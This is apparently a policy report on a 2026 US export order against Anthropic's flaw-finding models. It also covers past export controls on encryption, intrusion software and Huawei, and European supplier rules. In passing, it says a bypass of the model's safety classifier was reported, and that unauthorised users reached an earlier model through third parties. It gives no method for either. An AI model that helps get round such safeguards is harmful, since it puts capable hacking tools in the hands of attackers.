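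Such access is possible, since unauthorised users had reached an earlier Mythos model through third parties. The military-intelligence rule would also fit a concern about China, but Lutnick needed some legal basis for the letter, and this rule may have been the most readily available. The settlement suggests that Amazon's report more likely prompted the order, because Anthropic trained a better classifier for Fable 5, which would not stop a Chinese group with a stolen login to Mythos 5.

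The official who spoke to Axios also gave a reason that got less attention, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The National Security Agency's leadership had described Mythos 5 as able to find flaws in many classified systems within hours, according to STL Partners' *What the Mythos ban means for AI sovereignty*. If the official was right, the government was giving itself a head start over others who might look for the same flaws, much as Glasswing gives Cisco a head start over Huawei. Kessler told Congress only that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and "wasn't based on a phone call".

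### Who lost scanning

The South Korean organisations had waited eight weeks to join Glasswing, then lost access within two weeks. Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* that the four named publicly had login credentials but were not yet actively using the model. They therefore lost access before starting their projects and had no work in progress to lose.

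The order's effect in Europe is less clear. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among those that lost access, but also reports that Anthropic was still negotiating ENISA's access a few days before the order. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one.

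Glasswing partners may also have kept their older tool. Anthropic said the order did not affect any of its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, the model partners had been scanning with since April. If so, an established partner such as Cisco lost only the newest version, and only for two weeks if it was on the approved list. Even a complete two-week stop would probably have done most partners little harm, because their engineers already had a backlog of findings to work through. A six-month suspension would do more harm, as would one that began while attackers were using a flaw that defenders had not yet located.

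Security professionals objected anyway. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. More than 80 security executives signed the letter, which argued that the government had overstated the threat, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that attackers probably already had models almost as powerful, so the order mainly restrained defenders. That argument is strongest if the model is only slightly better than what attackers have, but in that case defenders also lost less by going without it.

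### The conditions of return

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to let the government test powerful new models and their safeguards before release, and to report serious bypasses and misuse quickly.

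Lutnick wrote in his withdrawal letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary process.

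Anthropic made the promises, and the US government judges whether it has kept them. Foreign equipment makers have no part in these arrangements, but a dispute between Anthropic and the government can leave a vendor in Finland or South Korea without its scanner.

### What allied governments said and did

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission added that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the order, and Alexandra Geese, a German member of the parliament, said it showed that the US government saw Europe as an enemy. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took the order as proof of how exposed a country becomes when it relies too heavily on particular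 models. South Korea's science ministry said it was checking the facts. Ha Jung-woo, a former AI secretary to the South Korean president, wrote that this could happen again at any time and that countries needed their own capabilities.

France's response went furthest. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the government would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and said that France could not rely only on "the goodwill of certain partners". Lecornu also announced that the domestic intelligence agency had picked the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Neither purchase was for finding flaws in equipment. An intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new supplier within four days of the order, so Lecornu probably used the order as an occasion to announce decisions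 already under way.

The European Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a four-level scheme for grading the independence of cloud and AI infrastructure, on 3 June, nine days before the order, so it was not a response to it. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* argues that the order strengthened an existing European view of the United States as unreliable. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Anthropic, reported much more interest from abroad, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts disagreed about what to do next, and that European AI companies were well behind and short of data centres and electricity.

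No allied maker of network or industrial equipment appears to have left Glasswing or changed its scanning tools because of the order. SK Telecom, which had the most reason to complain, said it was monitoring the situation and talking to Anthropic. This supports the view that the order, which was soon reversed, changed little. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to how things stood before the government stepped in. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

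Bove was writing on 1 July, however, and the government's role has since grown. American officials have helped review top-tier applications since October. Vendors may also be responding in ways that outsiders can't see. Spencer Fane advises companies to cover the sudden loss of a model in their contracts and to ask suppliers to show that they can switch to a substitute. STL Partners, a consultancy for telecom operators, warns that a model can disappear overnight. Neither names a company that has taken such precautions.

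A second American supplier would give a vendor little protection against losing access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request that same month. An open-weight model running on the vendor's own computers would be safer because nobody outside could switch it off. Some of the best of these models are Chinese, so the surest protection for Nokia or Samsung against another American order might be a model from China, whose equipment makers the United States is trying to exclude.

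## Earlier US export controls on encryption, intrusion software and Huawei

Before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, drafted an export control on hacking tools in 2015 and cut Huawei off from most American technology in 2019. Each time, officials ran into the problem that a control strict enough to hurt a rival could also stop people from telling each other about flaws and fixing them.

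### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion. Until the end of 1996 the US government controlled much strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as weapons.

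President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued on 30 December, still required a licence for most exports to any country except Canada. (The bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent Anthropic its letter.) Companies could sell 56-bit encryption products abroad for two years if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read a message without its owner's help or knowledge. The bureau checked each company's progress every six months before renewing its permission.

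Exporters can normally argue that a control is pointless because foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere, but President Clinton ruled that argument out for encryption. He determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not review the facts about foreign availability without exposing secrets. The rules also let anyone mail a printed book of encryption source code to another country, while the same code on a diskette stayed under control.

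Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to distribute encryption software, sued over the licence requirement. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that the regulations worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme", requiring authors to get the government's permission before publishing. The digital-rights group EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* describes the ruling as holding that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The court cancelled the decision when it granted the government a rehearing before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the government changed the regulations, giving Bernstein much of what he wanted. On 11 April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department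 of Justice*.

The new regulations, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. American companies could sell encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses in nearly every country, usually after a technical review, and could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they told the bureau where it was. Exports to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. A later rule in the Federal Register (2002) let companies send mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

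The court case probably hastened the change, but commerce also mattered. Officials wrote in 2000 that if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members, they would ensure American exporters were not disadvantaged. Three years earlier, officials had not been allowed to consider foreign competition. In both periods, however, the bureau allowed for repairs. The 1996 rules let companies that had sold 56-bit products under the scheme keep correcting defects in them, and the 2000 rules kept patches for retail encryption eligible for export without an individual licence.

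The 1996 bargain looks much like the one that ended the June 2026 order. Commerce allowed exports in return for promises about how companies would build and manage their products, and it kept the power to withdraw permission. By January 2000 companies no longer had to promise key recovery to sell strong encryption abroad. If AI models follow the same course, Anthropic's commitments will lose their force once foreign customers can buy something comparable elsewhere. That may take longer than it did with encryption, because a capable programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, whereas training a Mythos-class model takes enormous computing power.

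### Why a published patch is outside export control

Commerce's export rules stop covering technology or software once someone publishes it. Under the current *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Someone can publish it by posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants to buy. An author can also send a manuscript to a foreign journal for review if the author intends the work to become public.

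Commerce restricts nearly everything that American companies send directly to Huawei. But a router maker needs no licence to post a patch on an open support page, where Huawei's engineers can download it like anyone else. The same goes for a public notice describing the flaw and for a fix to an open-source library such as wolfSSL. Releasing an open-weight AI model should not require a licence either, since anyone may download it.

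The exclusion for published material probably does not cover firmware that a maker gives only to customers with a support contract and forbids them to pass on. Published encryption software also stays under control unless its source code is public and meets further conditions, and router firmware usually contains encryption. Home-router firmware can often avoid this restriction because Commerce treats mass-market encryption more leniently, but firmware for a telecom operator's core network may not. The restriction should not affect a plain description of a flaw, which contains no encryption software.

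In principle, Commerce could also keep patches under export control after they are posted online, as it already does with some computer files that instruct a machine to make a gun. But a maker with customers in a hundred countries cannot easily give them a patch while hiding it from a competitor that owns the same router. Keeping patches from excluded vendors would therefore mean keeping them from many of the customers they protect.

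### The attempt to control intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 in 2015, that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology whose export they will control. China is not a member. In December 2013 the group added the systems used to create, deliver and communicate with "intrusion software", along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Intrusion software is, roughly, software built to get past a computer's defences and then take data from it or change how it runs. The additions allowed a government to stop a company from selling a hacking system to a foreign police force that might use it on dissidents.

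On 20 May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the Wassenaar controls in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products with zero-day exploit capabilities. The bureau interpreted the controlled knowledge to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers and network devices, and the controlled products to include some that companies use to test their own defences.

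Much security research could fall under that description. If a researcher in Texas had found a flaw in a German router and written a demonstration to prove it to the maker, sending the unpublished details to Germany might have required a licence. Discussing them with an Indian colleague at the next desk might have required one too, under the deemed export rule. Posting everything on a public website would have needed no licence, because published information was exempt. The draft therefore gave researchers a legal reason to publish a flaw before telling the company that could fix it, which is the opposite of coordinated disclosure.

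The bureau had asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and it received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licences would burden honest work, and that the control on knowledge could cripple research into flaws. Commerce decided that revising its draft would not be enough, and in 2016 and 2017 American negotiators sought to change the underlying text with the other Wassenaar countries.

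In December 2017 the group agreed on three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out:

- The entries for tools now referred to "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs software on someone else's machine and so fits malicious tools more closely.
- The control on knowledge no longer applied to information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident.
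- Products that only deliver ordinary software updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, were exempt.

The US definition of vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analysing it with them, provided the purpose is to resolve it. The exemption depends on the recipient's job and the sender's purpose, and the information shared can be exactly what an attacker would want.

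Commerce published its new rule on 21 October 2021 and, after a delay, brought it into force on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is much narrower for China. An American company generally needs a licence to send the tools to a Chinese government body or an ordinary Chinese business, but generally does not need one to send them to an American company's subsidiary there or to a bank, an insurer or a hospital. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break into a system without permission.

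The limits on private recipients in China do not apply to vulnerability disclosure, and the exemption for technical knowledge applies even when the recipient is a government body. An American researcher may therefore explain a flaw to a Chinese state agency responsible for getting it fixed, but may still need a licence to give the agency a controlled tool that exploits it.

Far fewer critics responded the second time, and the bureau received only 12 comments. One company said that researchers would have to check foreign partners for government ties before talking to them. Commerce agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because otherwise a government could obtain the tools through a private person acting for it. Others objected that researchers often share information that is not about fixing one particular flaw. Officials replied that much of this information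 was outside the control and promised written guidance, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022).

The bureau expected the control to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but offered no alternative figure. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms, at about half an hour each, and leaves out the larger cost of working out whether a form is needed.

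The lesson of 2015 for flaw-finding AI is that a control defined by what a technology can do will restrict defenders as well as attackers. The order on Mythos 5 had the same weakness, since it locked out South Korean and European defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic's October 2026 terms are closer to the 2017 compromise, because they let approved users do independent research if it ends in coordinated disclosure. The existing intrusion-software entries would be a poor basis for controlling the models themselves, because they cover software "specially designed" or modified for intrusion, which does not describe a general-purpose model well. Lutnick cited a different rule in June.

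### Huawei goes on the Entity List

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. For Huawei the requirement covered everything subject to American export rules, including ordinary commercial parts, and officials would normally refuse licences. A committee from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Commerce was able to withdraw its June 2026 letter to Anthropic after 18 days, but it is much harder for a company to get off the Entity List.

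The committee's case against Huawei relied on a federal indictment that accused the company of breaking American law and deceiving investigators, and had little to do with the quality of its code. Because the dispute was about conduct, Commerce wanted to deny Huawei technology whether or not its products were secure. If the dispute had been about bad software, letting Huawei fix it would have been an obvious remedy.

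Four days later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) restored some permissions for 90 days. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said operators needed time to make other arrangements, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) cited the needs of rural broadband networks and existing owners of Huawei phones. Officials extended the licence several times, finally to 13 August 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Temporary General License*, 2020). By then the listing covered Huawei and 114 affiliates.

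The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, added another 38 affiliates and let the temporary licence end. It kept only one of the licence's permissions.

| Activity allowed from 20 May 2019 | Position after 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|
| Supporting existing Huawei networks, including updates and patches | Needs a licence |
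| Supporting existing Huawei handsets, including updates and patches | Needs a licence |
| Telling Huawei about flaws in its products, as part of security research on equipment in use | Allowed permanently |
| Working with Huawei on 5G standards | Dropped from the temporary licence; a separate rule of June 2020 allows some of it |

The separate rule on standards let American companies release less sensitive technology to listed companies when they were helping to write or revise a technical standard. Phones and base stations from different makers work together only because they follow common standards, which engineers from rival companies negotiate in international bodies. Officials had earlier dropped standards work from the temporary licence, and American companies complained that they needed to take part to influence the standards. Since 2024 the rule has also covered some software and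 cryptography, provided the standard is public or the participants intend to publish it. The rule also helps security, because a weakness in a 5G standard can affect Ericsson's base stations as much as Huawei's, and engineers from both companies may have to agree on the correction.

### Why Washington wanted Huawei's flaws fixed

Before ending the temporary licence, the bureau asked for public comment and received 25 responses. Thirteen came from companies and trade associations, which all wanted the licence to continue. The other 12 came from individuals or anonymous writers, most of whom wanted it ended immediately. The bureau agreed with the individuals on ordinary maintenance and with the companies on reporting security flaws, and called the companies' comments on cybersecurity particularly persuasive.

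They argued that a flaw in a Huawei device mainly harms the device's owner. According to an association of rural carriers, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment, and their customers had no part in the dispute. One commenter added that networks connect to one another, so "security is only as strong as its weakest link". Attackers who take over a Huawei phone or router can use it against people who have never bought anything from Huawei. Reporting a flaw gives Huawei some help by improving its product for free, but it doesn't give the company American chips or software to build the next one. Commerce judged that the added security justified this help to Huawei.

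The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* describes the permission's sole purpose as security research on networks and equipment already in operation, so the permission may not cover a flaw in a Huawei product that nobody has installed yet. It also does not restore the earlier permission to supply patches. An American company whose component causes a flaw can apparently warn Huawei but may need a licence to send a fix privately. The company could avoid needing a licence by publishing the patch for everyone.

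The exemption also doesn't require the government to report flaws that its own agencies find. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Huawei's base stations may prefer to keep it secret, especially if a foreign adversary uses the same base stations. Commerce removed a legal obstacle for people who want Huawei's flaws fixed, but that doesn't show that everyone in Washington wanted them fixed.

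This exemption matters more in 2026 than it did when people found flaws one at a time. If an approved operator scans its Huawei base stations with a Mythos-class model, it can legally send Huawei several hundred results at once.

### Whether the listing weakened Huawei

Commerce also tried to cut Huawei off from chips made outside the United States. On 15 May 2020 it began to require a licence for certain foreign-made chips that used Huawei's own designs, if the factory relied on particular American software or equipment. Commenters pointed out that Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August Commerce extended the requirement to chips that would go into Huawei's products regardless of who designed them, and to any sale in which Huawei took part. An industry association asked for an exemption for kinds of chip that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. Commerce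 refused, but agreed to consider licences case by case for items that could support only 4G and earlier equipment.

One commenter in that process made an argument that people still debate. If Washington wanted to keep Huawei from designing its own chips, the commenter wrote, it should let American companies sell Huawei theirs. A company that can buy a good chip has less reason to spend years developing one, and its money goes to American suppliers. Commerce kept its presumption of refusal. The case for refusing is that every chip sold helps Huawei sell equipment now, and that replacing American suppliers takes Huawei time and money, which gives competitors a chance to get ahead.

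Both effects seem to have happened. Huawei has since built substitutes, selling phones with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and processors made in China. It probably paid a good deal for them, and they are not necessarily as good or as cheap as what they replaced. Six years after the listing, Huawei was still the world's largest seller of radio network equipment, and it gained market share outside China in the first half of 2026. Those rankings cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how much larger Huawei would have been without the controls, and part of its strength comes from the Chinese market.

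Withholding a flaw-finding model puts less pressure on Huawei than withholding chips did. Huawei needed a factory with specialised, hard-to-buy machines to replace foreign chips, whereas it can start checking its own code with an open-weight model on computers it already has. It has strong reason to build a substitute in both cases, but the first version costs much less with AI. A temporary disadvantage can still do harm, because attackers may use flaws that Huawei's tools missed in the meantime.

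### Controlling an object and controlling a service

Customers usually have some time to adapt to export controls on encryption code, hacking tools and chips, because they keep what they already have. The US government cannot take back a program once someone abroad has downloaded it. Chips that Huawei received before the rules changed keep working in the products that contain them, and controls on chips take effect as stocks run down. In May 2020, officials also gave foreign factories a grace period for chips already in production.

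Customers never hold a model that runs as a service in its developer's data centre, so when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nobody had a copy to fall back on. Cutting off such a service therefore takes effect much faster than cutting off the supply of chips.

American export law fits physical objects better than hosted models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, but a hosted model stays where it is. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order raised a similar difficulty. An answer sent abroad could still count as an export if it contained controlled technology, which would depend on what the user had asked. That makes it hard to write a general rule for the service, and may be one reason Commerce used a letter to a single company.

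Shutting off a service also leaves customers with the answers they already have. A Glasswing partner that had scanned its firmware in May still had its list of flaws after Anthropic switched off the newer models in June. Such a list is a small file that is easy to copy, and each entry stays useful until someone independently finds and fixes the flaw. If the partner publishes a patch, the information is no longer subject to export controls. If it reports a flaw in a Huawei product to Huawei, the 2020 exemption covers the report as long as the equipment is in use. The 2017 amendments protect similar reports to other foreign makers.

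The government can decide within hours who may search for flaws, but export law lets the searchers choose whether to report what they find. An American company that finds a serious flaw in a Huawei base station and tells nobody does not violate any of the export controls described here, although it may break the terms under which it got the model.

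## Huawei in European telecom networks

Britain spent ten years inspecting Huawei's source code with the company's cooperation. The record of those inspections is the best public evidence of whether reading a distrusted supplier's software leads anyone to trust the supplier. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over which products they examined. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British security official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the work every year. The accountants Ernst & Young checked annually that Huawei's headquarters could not steer the centre.

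### What the inspectors found

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei equipment. By 2017–18, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave only limited assurance of this.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, which covers 2019, gives the fullest account of the defects. That year the centre's staff in Banbury examined 42 products and four complete installations, among them early 5G base stations and a 4G core, the central part of a mobile network that verifies subscribers' identities and routes their traffic. Many flaws were basic, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and errors that could put equipment out of service. Huawei's programmers broke the company's own secure coding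 rules. Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of the 5G base station software, and the staff had to study each one.

Some equipment for fixed broadband lines had flaws so serious that operators took what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws but in doing so added a command that switched off other protections. Many circuit boards also ran an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of those circuit boards.

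Inspecting source code helps only if the software in the network was built from that code. The staff first tried to confirm this in 2011 but failed because Huawei had been handing over only part of its code. By the end of 2019 they had confirmed the match, which engineers call binary equivalence, for eight product builds. Huawei promised to make this check possible for every network product sold in Britain from December 2020.

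The number of reported flaws rose well above the 2018 level. The NCSC attributed the rise to the inspectors' growing skill and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. Flaw counts from AI scans can also rise without the products getting worse.

The board again gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risk. Even that was possible only because the inspections had given British officials a fairly good understanding of the defects. Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so there is no equivalent public evidence about their code to compare with the evidence against Huawei's.

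The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, and a decade of inspection produced no public evidence of sabotage. The agency warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects, but knew of no case in which anyone had done so in Britain.

The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019. Even under this cooperative arrangement, the British state sometimes knew about a flaw before Huawei did.

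### The decision of July 2020

On 28 January 2020, despite limited assurance about Huawei and two critical public reports, the UK government let operators keep using suppliers that it considered riskier than others. Operators had to stay within certain limits and follow a security plan that the NCSC had designed for each supplier. The plan for Huawei included the work at Banbury.

On 14 July the government reversed its decision and announced a timetable for removing Huawei from 5G networks by 2027 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*). Since its earlier decision, the United States had restricted Huawei's supply of foreign-made chips. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the NCSC feared that it and the inspectors could no longer give enough assurance about some products.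 Huawei was already replacing American components, and the inspectors would have had to examine each new design. Washington had also been pressing London for a ban, so the official reason may not have been the only one. The Oversight Board, which had documented the defects, had no input into the decision.

American sanctions thus made Huawei's equipment harder to inspect, and Britain removed it partly for that reason. The sanctions also delayed deliveries of some testing tools to the Banbury centre, which inspected the equipment and was on the US Entity List as a unit of Huawei's British company. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list but still belonged to Huawei. Today, Anthropic's ownership rule would bar such a company from scanning Huawei's code with Mythos, though an approved operator such as BT apparently could do so.

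The staff finished 30 reports in 2020 despite the pandemic. Huawei fixed every vulnerability they reported that year, and only a quarter of the boards with the old operating system still needed attention. The oversight board nonetheless saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* records that Huawei preferred to quote the praise, including the words "sustained progress".

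Both descriptions fit the evidence. Huawei fixed the flaws that inspectors found, but it kept writing flawed code. An AI model could have helped 40 people find flaws much faster, but the board mainly complained about how Huawei built and maintained software, and finding more flaws would not have fixed that.

### How the EU would identify a high-risk supplier

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission published a draft law to replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Its proposed test for suppliers hardly depends on their code. Until then the EU had relied on its 5G toolbox, a set of recommended measures that each government applied as it saw fit. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the draft would require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks and extend checks on suppliers to 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport.

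The draft, in the text published by the Council of the EU, begins with a risk assessment. The Commission or any three member states can request one, and national experts would have six months to complete it. The Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern if it posed a "serious and structural non-technical risk". To decide, officials would look at three main questions:

- Does the country make companies tell its authorities about vulnerabilities before anyone is known to have exploited them?
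- Can its courts and democratic institutions correct such practices?
- Do hackers operate from its territory while its government fails to help stop them?

The Commission would then list the suppliers based in that country or controlled by its state, its companies or its citizens. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that control means decisive influence, including through intermediate companies, and that a supplier with its executive management in the country would also count. If a supplier did not answer questions about its ownership in time, officials could assume that the designated country controlled it. Officials would not assess product quality at this stage.

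Operators would have at most 36 months from the list's publication to remove those suppliers' components from the key parts of mobile networks. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. An operator that kept the equipment could be fined up to 7 percent of its group's worldwide annual turnover, so the penalties would fall on Huawei's customers.

Listed suppliers could also no longer hold European cybersecurity certificates, help write European cybersecurity standards or bid for public contracts for key equipment. Authorities would withdraw their existing certificates. This is harsher than American policy, which lets American companies work with Huawei on standards.

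A supplier could ask for an exemption, and the Commission would have nine months to answer. The supplier would have to offer clear evidence that the designated state could not interfere with its products in any way, which a scan that found no vulnerabilities would not prove. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could also ban the components of one foreign company without designating its country, if they posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states.

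### What the member states changed

National governments began to object in the spring. In a progress report of 22 May, they asked for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers and a better account of the likely effects, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, backed their position in a non-binding opinion on the case of the Estonian operator Elisa Eesti, writing that each state decides how to protect its national security.

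In September, EU governments proposed a looser deadline for removing risky suppliers. The time allowed could depend on the level of security risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites a document seen by Reuters.

A bigger change followed in late November, when Politico reported that governments had dropped the power to designate countries. They feared trade retaliation from Beijing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators would assess individual companies and could still ban or remove their equipment, while risks from foreign countries would feed into assessments of whole sectors. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change, but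 Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence.

At the start of December the law was still a draft. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, considered a political agreement by then a possible goal, and the Parliament has an equal say in the result. The Commission cannot publish a list of high-risk suppliers before the law is adopted, so the removal period has not started.

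Designating its home country would have put Huawei on the list almost automatically. Without that designation, officials will have to explain why the company itself is a risk. How they would do this is not yet public, but a case against a single company invites more argument about evidence than a case against every company from a country. China influenced the text without using AI, because European exporters have a lot to lose in the Chinese market.

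### What removal would cost

In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the European Commission expects removal to cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over three years, or roughly €10 billion to €13 billion in all. It adds that investment in trusted suppliers could grow by up to €2 billion a year over the same period. GSMA Intelligence, the GSMA's research arm, puts the cost at about €35 billion to €40 billion, around three times as much.

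Each source has an interest in its figure. GSMA's members would pay for the work, and the Commission wants its law to look affordable. Part of the gap probably comes from what each side counts. An operator would have to replace an old base station eventually, so a low estimate might include only the cost of doing it early. A high estimate might include the whole replacement, plus the labour of integrating and testing new equipment beside the old. Both estimates could have been made in good faith, but neither includes the cost of an attack that removal might prevent.

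The cost would also fall unevenly across countries. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has argued for years against Chinese equipment, estimated in 2022 that Chinese companies had provided 59 percent of Germany's 5G access equipment. Countries that chose Ericsson or Nokia would pay little, which helps explain why governments disagree about the deadline.

The chief executives of 17 European operators warned in a joint statement that removing the equipment could use up money meant for 5G and 6G, disrupt services and annoy customers. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered the statement prominently in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper has an obvious interest in the argument, but the executives' concern is their own. Their companies bought the equipment legally, and many have good commercial reasons to keep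 it.

Austrian operators asked for technical criteria and certification to decide which equipment is safe. Huawei similarly objected in January that the draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act judged suppliers by country of origin rather than by evidence or technical standards. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Chinese companies had followed the law in Europe and never endangered its security, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei*.

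Huawei's argument has some force, since the British inspectors, whose public examination was the most thorough, did not blame the Chinese state for the flaws they found. But the same inspectors found the company's engineering poor year after year, so a technical test would not obviously have favoured it.

The Commission's best reply is that a certificate, like any scan, covers neither the next update nor a government order to stop deliveries. The draft counts dependence on one supplier as a risk in itself, because telephone networks and power grids could fail if that supplier withdrew. Replacing the equipment takes years, so a government that waits for proof of hostile intent will act too late. These arguments don't show that Beijing is likely to order a halt, and sceptics can fairly ask how much money should be spent to guard against a small probability.

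### Eighty-four flaws in mobile core software

In a July 2026 study, *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks*, Lin, Wang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran a system of AI agents on seven programs for the cores of 4G and 5G mobile networks. The team found 84 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 83, and 81 received entries in the public catalogue.

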